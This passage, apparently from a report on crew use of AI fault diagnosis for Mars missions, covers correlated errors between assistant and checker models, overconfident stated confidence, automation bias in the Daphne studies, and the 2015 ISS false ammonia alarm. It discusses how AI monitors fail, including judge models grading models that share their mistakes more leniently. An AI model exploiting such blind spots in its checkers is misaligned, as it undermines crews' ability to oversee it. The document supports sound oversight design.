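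Suppose the crew has an assistant and a differently built model, the checker, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If the checker is also wrong in half the cases the assistant gets wrong, both are wrong in 5 per cent. The table shows the results for 1,000 diagnoses. The last row assumes that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

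| | Independent errors | Checker errs on half of the assistant's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only the assistant wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Only the checker wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The crew starts with a 10 per cent risk that the assistant is wrong. Agreement from an independent checker cuts the risk to about an eighth of that, but agreement from the overlapping checker cuts it by less than half. If the crew multiplies the assistant's error rate by the overlapping checker's, it will think that both models are wrong in 1 case in 100, when they are actually both wrong in 1 in 20.

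In both columns, the assistant is wrong in half of the cases where it and the checker disagree, so a disagreement is useful with either checker. The overlapping checker disagrees less often, so it catches 50 of the assistant's 100 errors rather than 90.

### How often different models share mistakes

Real models are usually closer to the right-hand column. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, with more choices per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. At the 60 per cent rate, the two models in the example above would give the same wrong answer in 30 of the 50 cases where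 both are wrong, and an agreed answer would be wrong 3.4 per cent of the time.

After the researchers allowed for other factors, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different developers. Choosing a second model from a different company therefore removes only a little of the overlap. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to nearly 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

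More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and their measure accounted for two accurate models often agreeing because both are right.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) supports this with a test in which much newer AI models had to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three combined were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding three Gemini models lowered the average correlation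 to 0.44, the same as in the right-hand column of the example.

Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models gave as much information as 1.6 independent ones. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 questions about writing systems.

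By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from the same two families on 568 forecasting questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between their errors. Two models can evidently be nearly independent on one kind of task and make much the same mistakes on another.

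These experiments used exam questions, judgements and forecasts, not spacecraft faults, so engineers have to measure the overlap for the ship's own models. They could replay faults with known causes and count how many of the assistant's errors the checker repeats. They would need many cases, because even if the assistant gets 30 of 300 wrong and the checker repeats 15 of those errors, the true overlap could be anywhere from about 32 to 68 per cent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring again after every update to a model.

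### Making the second opinion more independent

The most obvious step is to choose a checker with a different developer, design and training data. A weaker model may also help, because it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models that anyone can download, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

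Suppose such a model checks an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the answers they agree on are wrong about 5.4 per cent of the time, which is no better than with the accurate checker whose errors overlap with the assistant's. The accurate checker disagrees with the assistant on 10 per cent of questions. The weak one would disagree on 37 per cent, and the assistant would be right in most of those cases.

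The crew should give the checker the sensor data directly, because a checker that receives only the assistant's summary cannot detect a reading that the assistant left out. Preferably, the data should include readings from an instrument that the assistant did not use.

The crew should also ask the checker for its own diagnosis, without showing it the assistant's, and then compare the two. A language model bases its output on all the text it receives, so a suggested diagnosis can steer it towards the same answer. A checker asked to grade the assistant's diagnosis may also be too lenient if the two models tend to make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others and found that they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, from the Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent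 correct and a larger Llama model as 67 per cent, although the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

A checker that isn't a language model can be even more independent. A physics model calculates what the instruments should show if a diagnosis is true. The leak test described earlier, which corrects the cabin pressure for temperature, is a simple one. A rule-based diagnoser follows a list of conditions that engineers wrote. Neither is likely to repeat a mistake that a language model picked up from its training text, and engineers can inspect every line of both. But a physics model can be wrong if its equations leave something out, such as moisture, and a rule-based diagnoser covers only the faults its engineers thought of.

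### What a stated confidence is worth

A crew might ask each model how sure it is instead. This would help if the model were calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested this on question-answering tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 98 per cent confidence but was right about 82 per cent of the time. A crew that took its confidence literally would expect about 1 wrong answer in 50 and get about 9. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean tasks and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

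Combining two confident answers makes the problem worse. If the assistant and the checker each give an answer with 98 per cent confidence, a crew that multiplies the two chances of error will conclude that both are wrong in only 1 case in 2,500. But if each is actually wrong 18 per cent of the time, and the checker is wrong in half the cases the assistant gets wrong, both are wrong in 9 cases in 100.

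Choosing the most accurate model does not guarantee good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Two models were better calibrated than the human tester, so current models can achieve good calibration.

The small models that fit easily on a spacecraft may do much worse. Models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave nearly maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they were right or wrong, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that answered only 16 to 29 per cent of hard questions correctly gave confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

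Engineers can correct some of this before launch by testing the assistant on known faults and having the display show how often it was right at each level of confidence. A stated "98 per cent" might then appear as "right in 82 of 100 tests". If they have access to the model's internal values, they may be able to correct more. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have an internal signal of their accuracy that their stated confidence does not reflect. Adjusting the stated figure to match this signal improved calibration four to seven times. Neither correction is reliable for faults unlike those in the tests, when the crew would most need an accurate confidence figure.

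### Power and computing on board

Small models use little electricity. In *EdgeReasoning* (2025), models with 7 to 8 billion parameters used about 26 to 210 joules per multiple-choice question on a compact NVIDIA computer. At the upper figure, a thousand questions a day would use about 58 watt-hours, about as much as a 60-watt bulb uses in an hour. Longer answers would use more. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026) reported that a smaller computer of the same family drew between 10.8 and 32 watts, but did not test it under radiation.

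Memory is a tighter limit. The 26-billion-parameter model in Lopez-Francos and colleagues' prototype would need about 13 gigabytes if compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It would just fit in that smaller computer's 16 gigabytes, leaving too little room for a second model of the same size. The crew would have to load the models in turn or carry a second computer. A second computer with its own power supply would also put the checker in a separate fault containment region.

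Larger models can run in space, but they need more power. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026) notes that one satellite has run Google's Gemma model on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip that draws several hundred watts. NASA is developing a radiation-hardened processor that delivers 100 times as much computing per watt as its older ones and can run AI on board, according to *Enabling Reliable, Fault-Tolerant Autonomous Lunar Habitats with High-Performance Spaceflight Computing*. To handle errors that still occur, *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, including error-correcting memory, repeating critical calculations or doing them in different ways, and sanity checks on outputs.

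The crew time spent settling disagreements may be a greater burden than the hardware. In the example where each model is right 90 per cent of the time, the overlapping pair disagrees on 100 of 1,000 diagnoses. A physics check such as the leak test can settle some of these disagreements in minutes.

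## How well people catch an AI's wrong diagnosis

When no gauge or physics check can quickly settle a doubtful diagnosis, a crew member has to read the AI assistant's display and decide whether to believe it. People can trust the assistant too much or too little.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking at other evidence. A crew with this bias may shut down a healthy pump because the assistant diagnosed a failure, or miss a real fault because the assistant did not flag it.

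*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, even though gauges that were always correct contradicted it.

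People also ignore correct reports. The alarm fatigue described earlier is one cause, and Atf and Lewis warn of a similar "cry-wolf effect". Overconfidence may be another. In a study by He and Buijsman, people predicted the outcome of loan applications with an AI's help. They relied on the AI too little, even after the researchers explained its accuracy with familiar analogies. The researchers suspect that the participants overestimated their own ability at the task.

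A crew that tries to avoid one error can easily commit more of the other. Suppose an assistant gives 100 diagnoses and 90 are right:

| What the crew does | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Right diagnoses rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects one in ten, whether right or wrong | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Rejects 6 in 10 of the wrong ones and 1 in 30 of the right ones | 4 | 3 | 7 |

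This crew does worse if it is suspicious of all the computer's diagnoses than if it trusts them all. It does better than blind trust only if it can tell the wrong diagnoses from the right ones.

### Daphne in the laboratory and in HERA

Daniel Selva and his colleagues at Texas A&M University built an assistant called Daphne to study how people work with such a system. Daphne monitors readings from a spacecraft's life-support equipment and flags any outside the normal range. It then compares the pattern with known faults and displays likely causes and repair procedures.

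Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, tested Daphne on 12 people with an average age of about 25. Each person tried to resolve five faults with Daphne and five without it in a virtual copy of a NASA habitat. They resolved an average of 4.1 with Daphne and 2.7 without. Their mental workload, on a standard scale from 0 to 100, was 46 with Daphne and 66 without.

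The probability of so large a gain in resolved faults by chance was 0.002. But with only 12 people, the estimate of how much Daphne helped is imprecise. If that probability comes from an ordinary paired test, which compares each person's two scores, the average gain for people like these could be from about 0.6 to 2.2 faults out of five.

The team then moved to the real habitat, the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where crews of four live in isolation for 45 days. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for the first crew. Each person worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder faults, again using Daphne for half of them.

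After that first crew, Selva and colleagues wrote that all results so far showed significant improvements with Daphne. Eight crews, or 32 people, eventually took part, and Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne made no significant difference to how long they took to resolve faults, although people in the laboratory had resolved more faults in less time with Daphne.

Selva attributes part of the difference to experience. The laboratory participants were graduate students, while the HERA crews included engineers, pilots and other professionals who had more training and time to practise with Daphne. In an interview with the podcast This Week in Space (2025), he also pointed to what each group used when working without Daphne. The students had a manual of about ten pages, while the HERA crews had a one-page emergency chart, based on the kind used on the ISS, that matched patterns of readings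 to causes and procedures. Selva suspects that a chart works as well as an assistant, and perhaps faster, for simple or familiar faults, but that an assistant helps more with complex faults nobody has seen before.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiments cannot confirm it, because experience, practice time and the chart all changed at once. Eight HERA crews are also too few to rule out a modest effect of Daphne on speed. But a Mars crew will have professional training and good charts, so its situation will be closer to the HERA comparison than to the laboratory one. To judge whether an assistant is worth carrying, engineers should compare it with the best chart they can write.

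*Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) reports that Daphne's speech recognition, already imperfect in the laboratory, got much worse in the HERA habitat, probably because of echoes, and the team abandoned the spoken interface for those missions.

Neither experiment shows how well people catch a wrong diagnosis. Selva said in the interview that Daphne almost always gave the right answer in these studies, so participants had good reason to trust it. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) compared participants' scores on a standard trust survey. The average was 30.7 for the 12 laboratory participants. For 16 people from four HERA missions, it was 26.0 when they worked alone and 30.6 when they worked in groups. The gap between the laboratory participants and the people working alone in HERA is only slightly larger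 than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Selva noticed that a couple of pilots were more reluctant to use Daphne because they felt responsible for the outcome.

### When the assistant is wrong or unsure

Researchers have to make an assistant less accurate on purpose to find out how people cope with wrong diagnoses. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, randomly assigning 30 people to assistants with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone diagnosed faults in two sessions, one with explanations of the assistant's recommendations and one without.

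The assistant's accuracy significantly affected how well people diagnosed the faults, how hard they found the work and how confident they were in their own answers. It had no significant effect on how much they trusted the assistant.

The effect on performance shows that people could not fully make up for a poor assistant. Some may have accepted its wrong diagnoses, while others may have rejected them but failed to find the right cause themselves. A count of correct diagnoses doesn't separate these two problems, which need different training. Crew members who accept wrong diagnoses need to practise checking them, and those who reject them but get stuck need to know the equipment better.

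If people trust a poor assistant about as much as a good one, as the result for trust suggests, crew members can't judge the computer's accuracy by how much they trust it. A tally of how often its past diagnoses proved right would be a better guide.

But a small experiment can miss a real effect. If each group had ten people, a comparison of two groups would miss even a quite large difference in trust, one standard deviation, more than 40% of the time. Selva said in his 2025 interview that when the team varied Daphne's accuracy in later studies, trust rose and fell depending on whether it was right. Both findings could be true. Trust may drop after an obvious mistake and recover before the end-of-session survey, and people cannot lose trust over mistakes they never notice.

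An assistant's diagnosis can also be uncertain, for example when two causes fit the readings almost equally well. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, gave people a balanced set of clear and uncertain cases. Daphne described the likelihood of each cause in words in one session, and gave numbers and a detailed justification in the other.

People did significantly worse on the uncertain cases, and their trust, reliance on Daphne, satisfaction and confidence also fell. The numbers and justifications were especially helpful on these cases, but the researchers added both at once, so the experiment cannot show which helped. It also does not show that people would catch a confident mistake, because an uncertain diagnosis comes with a warning. The tests of model confidence showed that an assistant can be wrong while displaying 98 per cent confidence.

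### When an explanation helps and when it misleads

In the 30-person experiment, people performed better, trusted the assistant more and felt more confident when it explained its recommendations. An explanation can improve performance by helping people judge whether a diagnosis is right, or simply by persuading them to accept it. Persuasion works well as long as the assistant is usually right, but it makes a wrong diagnosis harder to catch.

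HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment in which people without medical training judged whether pictures of moles showed cancer. Every type of explanation made them more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations from a language model were especially persuasive.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues measured the two effects separately in *Fool Me Once?* (2024). They asked 85 doctors and medical students to examine 80 chest X-rays each, with an AI that suggested a finding for every image and was right 70 per cent of the time. The AI gave no explanation for some images, and for the others it gave a written explanation, a map of the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced it, or both. Three radiologists had scored the factual accuracy of each explanation, regardless of whether the AI's finding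 was right.

Over all the images, no type of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy. Large effects appeared when the researchers separated right findings from wrong ones:

| Situation | Effect on the clinicians |
|---|---|
| The AI is wrong and gives only a written explanation | They are about 6 points less accurate than with a map and 7 points less than with both |
| The AI is wrong, but most facts in its written explanation are correct | They are 10 points more likely to agree with it than with no explanation |
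| The quality of the explanation matches the finding (good facts for a right one, poor facts for a wrong one), and they see both text and map | They are 6 points more accurate than with no explanation |

A wrong diagnosis is particularly dangerous when the facts supporting it are accurate. Suppose the assistant reports a clogged air filter and explains that the displayed pressure difference across it has risen for three weeks and that the filter is past its usual replacement date. Both statements are true, but the sensor has drifted and the filter is clean. A crew that checks only those statements will find no mistake and may replace the filter unnecessarily.

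The clinicians also liked the written explanations best. They thought the version with only maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with only text, although all the versions were equally accurate. Engineers therefore have to test each display by planting wrong diagnoses and counting how many the astronauts accept, rather than just asking astronauts which display they prefer.

One way to reduce the risk is to show the evidence beside the explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same screen. They rated these documents the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed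 weak or flawed.

Where the evidence appears probably affects whether people check it. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people had to follow links to see the sources, and they opened at least one only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. A spacecraft display should therefore put the readings next to the diagnosis, where a tired astronaut will see them without opening another page.

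If the sensor has drifted, the readings on the screen will support the wrong diagnosis, so the crew still needs an independent check, such as inspecting the filter.

### Four habits for the crew

These experiments suggest four habits. The evidence for them is uneven, and none has had a test on a real deep-space crew.

| Habit | What the crew does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write first | Before seeing the assistant's diagnosis, each person notes the likeliest cause and the readings that support it. | Tested in medicine, with mixed results |
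| Argue against the machine | One person looks for the best rival explanation. | Only reasonable |
| Look for disproof | The crew names an observation that would count against the diagnosis, then makes it. | Only reasonable, though Daphne's developers planned to build it in |
| Train with planted errors | Instructors put wrong diagnoses into simulated faults. | Tested in a small laboratory experiment |

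If crew members write down their own diagnosis before seeing the computer's, its answer can't shape their first impression. In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

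That is close to the general suspicion in the second row of the earlier table. If the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time and agreement falls equally for right and wrong diagnoses, nine out of ten of the extra disagreements will be over correct ones. The crew should therefore respond to a disagreement by taking a measurement rather than rejecting the diagnosis. The notes can be very short, but there is no time for them when an alarm leaves only seconds to respond.

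The written notes can also help the crew choose who argues against the assistant, because someone who has already written down a different cause has a real case to make. If everyone agrees with the assistant, the commander can give the job to a different person each time, so that nobody becomes known as the one who always objects. The Daphne experiments compared people with and without the assistant, or with different versions of it, so they cannot show whether such a role would help.

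Someone trying to disprove a diagnosis needs an observation that would look different if the diagnosis were wrong. Dutta and colleagues gave an example in their 2022 plans for a more interactive version of Daphne. If the readings fit both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor, Daphne would prompt an astronaut to look at the filter, then combine the answer with the sensor data. The version they had already tested could not use such observations.

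Some illustrative numbers show how much one look can achieve. Suppose the crew thinks a clogged filter is 90 per cent likely and a faulty sensor 10 per cent. A clogged filter looks dirty 95 per cent of the time, while a filter that isn't clogged looks dirty only 10 per cent of the time. If the astronaut finds a clean filter, the chance that it is clogged falls to:

*(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.33, or 33 per cent*

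If the filter is dirty, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. Reading the same sensor again would barely change the original 90 per cent.

### Training with planted errors

A crew may get very little practice at catching the assistant's mistakes during the voyage. If the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that it correctly diagnoses all of the five or so urgent incidents expected in three years is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Most crews would then never see it misdiagnose an urgent incident, and the rest would first face such a mistake during an emergency.

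J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested a remedy in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Their 24 participants managed a simulated life-support system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses than the others did. They still did not check everything, and some participants in the experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. The aid was also a conventional program that did not give fluent explanations as a language model does.

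A training programme for a Mars crew could build on this result, though the details below are only plausible and would need testing. Instructors should mix wrong diagnoses with plenty of right ones and count both the wrong ones accepted and the right ones rejected, because a crew that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Some of the wrong diagnoses should come with accurate facts and a persuasive explanation. In other exercises, the assistant should report nothing while a fault develops, so that the crew also practises noticing faults the assistant has missed.

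The crew needs many such exercises before their score is reliable. If they catch 15 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be from about 51 to 91 per cent. They should also continue the exercises during the voyage, because skills fade over the years. These exercises should run only on a simulator that is clearly separate from the ship's displays. If instructors planted errors in the live system, an astronaut might dismiss a real warning as another test.

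## What to do when a report is in doubt

Practice at spotting wrong diagnoses helps only if the crew knows what to do next. During a real alarm, they usually cannot tell at first whether the report is true, and they may have to act before they find out. Flight controllers have long dealt with this problem, and a crew can follow much the same steps.

### The procedure

1. Make people safe first if delay could kill them. If there is plenty of time for checking, leave this step out, because safing has costs too.
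2. List the causes that could have produced the report. Always include a false indication.
3. For each cause, write down the confirming cues it predicts.
4. Take the measurement whose result would differ most between the causes on the list.
5. Update the list. A cause becomes less likely if the crew looked for its cues and found none, but it stays on the list while it is still too likely to ignore.
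6. Act on the leading cause, starting with a step the crew can reverse.
7. Verify the result by a separate route, which avoids the equipment that came under suspicion.

Steps 4 to 6 may take several rounds. Experts are most likely to go wrong at step 2, because they tend to list only the failures they know about. NASA (2018), a book by the space station's flight directors, reports that controllers had believed the failure behind the 2015 ammonia alarm was not credible. "The measurement is wrong" therefore belongs on the list even when nobody can explain how it could be wrong.

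Step 7 matters most after an apparent success. If the crew restarts a data unit and the alarm clears, they know only that the unit now sends a normal number, so they still have to test the air.

### Four questions from mission control

The four questions that Vera attributes to flight controllers fit into this procedure. The crew use the time to effect to decide whether to make themselves safe first and how long they can spend on the other steps. Step 3 consists mainly of looking for confirming cues. The question about a common cause applies twice, since one fault may explain several alarms or corrupt both the original report and the check on it.

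The next worst outcome is easier to forget because it hasn't happened yet. NASA gives the example of a module with two cooling pumps, A and B, each on its own power supply. If supply A fails, pump B keeps running, but the module will lose all cooling if pump B fails too. Controllers might therefore prepare a cable to run pump A from supply B before they investigate the failed supply.

In a training simulation on 24 April 2013, a data unit in the space station's US laboratory stopped communicating. The trainee in charge of life support noticed that the team could no longer detect an ammonia leak into the laboratory's cooling water. But restarting the unit would have shut down an air conditioner that the trainee wanted to dry out first, so the team put off the restart until the next day.

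The instructors then added an ammonia leak. No automatic alarm sounded, so the simulated crew noticed the leak only when they smelled the gas, and by then it may be too late to escape. The trainee controllers couldn't tell which of the two external ammonia loops was leaking, because the dead data unit also controlled the valves they needed for the test. They emptied both loops into space, and the crew never answered their calls. McTigue, Panontin and colleagues suggest in *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit* that with better support the trainees might have restored the data unit first and prepared for a leak.

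### The ammonia alarm of 14 January 2015

Less than two years later, another data unit falsely reported a leak. The water loop in the Node 2 module has an accumulator, a tank that absorbs changes in the water's volume. Ammonia is the only fluid that could enter such a loop from outside, so the software treats a high accumulator reading as a sign of an ammonia leak.

The alarm sounded at 2:49 a.m. in Houston, or 08:49 GMT. Drawing on engineers' notes from the day, Harding (2015) reports in *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* that the accumulator reading had jumped by 15 per cent, to about 55 per cent full. Two seconds after the alarm, three circuit cards in the data unit failed their built-in test. Those cards carried the accumulator reading, so controllers could no longer see the number that had set off the alarm.

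The station's software stopped the fans and closed the vents between modules. Dust had set off several false smoke alarms in the previous days, and Barry Wilmore, the commander, had reminded the crew to treat every alarm as real. He recalled that when he saw the ammonia light, he first thought "Well, that can't be right", and an instant later was shouting for masks. Samantha Cristoforetti wrote in a logbook published by the European Space Agency that she smelled no ammonia but didn't stay to check. The crew put on oxygen masks, moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, and closed the hatch.

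A few minutes later Houston told them it was a false alarm. Controllers had found no other signs of a leak, and the evidence pointed to a computer fault. The astronauts went back and were putting away the emergency equipment when Houston called again: "Ammonia leak. Execute emergency response." CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015) reports that cabin pressure was rising slightly, which controllers considered a more convincing sign of a real leak.

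Back in the Russian segment, the crew changed into respirators with ammonia filters and tested the air with Draeger tubes, whose contents change colour when they react with a particular gas. The air was clean, so they took the respirators off and waited.

Controllers on the ground stopped the pump in the suspect ammonia loop and released nitrogen to lower the loop's pressure. They did not release the ammonia, which would have crippled the station for a long time. Equipment that relied on the loop now had no cooling, so control centres in several countries worked out what to switch off before it overheated.

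### The missing cues

Controllers knew what a real leak should look like. The table combines Harding's account with the one in *The January 2015 Repressurization of ISS ATCS Loop B* (Ungar, Rankin and colleagues, 2015). The column for a faulty data unit follows from how such a unit behaves.

| Sign | Large leak | Small leak | Faulty data unit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator reading | Quickly reaches 100% | Rises slowly | Can show any value | Jumped at once to 55.62%, then no data |
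| Water loop pressure | Changes with the accumulator | Rises slowly | No real change | No instant change |
| Cabin pressure | Rises suddenly once the water loop bursts | Little change | No direct effect | Rose slightly, after the fans had stopped |
| Ammonia in the air | Soon measurable | May not be measurable for up to a day | None | None found |
| Data unit's self-test | Passes | Passes | May fail | Three cards failed |

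The accumulator reading fits neither a large leak nor a small one. The ammonia is at much higher pressure than the water, so a leak large enough to cause an instant jump would have gone on to fill the tank. A small leak would not have caused a jump.

The sources disagree about the pressure in the water loop. Harding's notes record a rise of about 5 kilopascals along with the jump in the accumulator, while Ungar and colleagues found no immediate change but mention a later increase. Both could be right if Harding's notes recorded the jump and the later pressure increase as one event.

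Cabin pressure misled controllers. Mike Suffredini, who managed the station programme, said it had looked like "a no-kidding pressure increase". Engineers later concluded that the response to the alarm had caused the increase. Harding lists the stopped ventilation, the equipment shutdowns and the crew's breathing masks as possible contributors. Masks release extra oxygen into the cabin, and air warms up without cooling, so either could have raised the pressure without a leak.

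Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose one ammonia alarm in 20 is real, and cabin pressure rises in 90 per cent of real leaks. If the crew believes that pressure rises in only 5 per cent of false alarms, a rise makes a leak 49 per cent likely:

*(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.49*

If stopping the fans and putting on masks makes the pressure rise in 60 per cent of false alarms, a pressure rise means there is only a 7 per cent chance of a leak. A crew listing the cues that would confirm a report should therefore also list the effects of their own safety measures.

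A 7 per cent chance of ammonia is still ample reason to shelter, so controllers were right to send the crew back. The earlier all-clear is harder to defend, because the evidence of a computer fault was good but only a few minutes old and still unverified. Ammonia from a small leak might also not have shown up in the air until the next day.

### Finding the fault and reopening the hatch

During the morning, while the crew remained in shelter, Jim Kelly told Wilmore from Houston that controllers were "not entirely convinced this is an ammonia leak". *ISS ammonia leak alarm suspected as false sensor indication* (Bergin, 2015) reports that Kelly suggested a combination of sensor problems, a faulty data unit and temperature effects as another possible explanation.

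Controllers restarted the pump in the Node 2 water loop to check its pressures, then switched the data unit off and on. The accumulator reading came back at its normal level. This strongly suggested that the original indication was false, but the new reading had come through the unit that had just failed, so they still needed a measurement of the air.

The station had an air quality monitor for this in the Japanese laboratory, but it was unplugged and the crew could not reach the socket from behind the closed hatch, so someone had to go in. The Moscow Times' *ISS Astronauts Leave Russian Segment After Ammonia Warning Proven False* (2015) puts the reopening at 20:05 GMT. Everyone put on respirators. Wilmore and Terry Virts went ahead to sample the air and found no ammonia.

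The crew had waited a little over 11 hours since the alarm. NASA's book gives nine hours, which doesn't match the time it gives for the alarm. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) puts the first telemetry at 3:58 a.m. Houston time, more than an hour after the time in the book. That is probably Eastern time mislabeled as Houston time, because NASA's *Space Station Update* (2015) gives about 4 a.m. Eastern, which is 3 a.m. in Houston.

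### What the false alarm cost

The ammonia loop was not ready to restart until four days after the alarm. The alarm was false, but the response to it had created a risk of a real leak. Lowering the pressure had let about 18 litres of ammonia vapour form in the loop, and the liquid standing in some of the outside pipes had cooled to around −30 °C. If engineers had simply refilled the loop, that liquid could have frozen the water in a heat exchanger. *How Can 4 Astronauts Do the Jobs of 80 Experts?* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) warns that a frozen heat exchanger can cause a disastrous ammonia leak.

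An earlier refilling procedure added ammonia in small amounts, with long waits for it to warm, and would have taken more than ten days. To see whether they could go faster, the engineers calculated the lowest temperature the metal in one heat exchanger would reach. A detailed computer model gave more than 15 °C, and a hand calculation gave 1.8 °C. They went ahead because even the lower figure was above freezing. Afterwards they found that the model had given the average temperature of a small section of metal instead of the temperature at its coldest point. If the hand calculation had come out below freezing, they would have had to explain the difference before opening a valve.

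### What a Mars crew would have lacked

Cristoforetti wrote that the astronauts in the Russian segment had very little to do except wait, because the control centres had the hard job. A crew near Mars would have had to do that job too. From inside their shelter, they would have needed to see the telemetry, restart the water loop, reset the data unit and choose which equipment to switch off. Controllers work with several large displays each, but McTigue and colleagues expect a crew to have something closer to a single laptop screen.

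They might not have had a shelter either. The Russian segment was safe because it used a different cooling system and the crew could close it off from the rest of the station. A Mars ship will have such a shelter only if its designers provide two compartments with separate air and cooling. The station's crew also had Soyuz capsules that could take them home, which a crew in deep space would not have.

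If Houston had sent the same two messages, the all-clear and then the order to evacuate, to a ship 22 light-minutes away, the crew would have received the all-clear at least 44 minutes after the alarm, based on data that was 44 minutes old. By then, their own displays might already have shown the pressure rise, and following the all-clear could have been dangerous. A crew therefore needs a rule that an all-clear from Earth applies only if nothing has changed since the data was recorded.

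A Mars crew would also need to understand the equipment well enough to doubt a normal display. Parisi and colleagues give an example from the 2013 cooling failure, when a valve jammed open although controllers had commanded it to bypass the cooling. A crew who saw only the command might have thought the loop was safe while dangerously cold fluid flowed through it. Crews should check for the effect of a command, such as a change in temperature, before they assume it worked.

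In January 2026 NASA asked companies what AI technology they had for detecting and diagnosing faults when a crew has no real-time help from Earth, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* (2026).

### An AI coordinator and an inspection robot

Lopez-Francos and colleagues have designed one possible solution. In their scenario, the 2015 alarm occurs on a ship on its way to Mars, and an AI assistant takes over part of the controllers' work by coordinating the investigation.

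The design separates actions that gather information from actions that change the ship. The coordinator can propose questions for the crew, data requests and robot inspections, but only from a fixed list, and another program checks each proposal. The coordinator cannot decide how likely a cause is, approve its own proposals or declare the problem solved. The crew must approve any change to the ship, except safing steps that engineers approved in advance.

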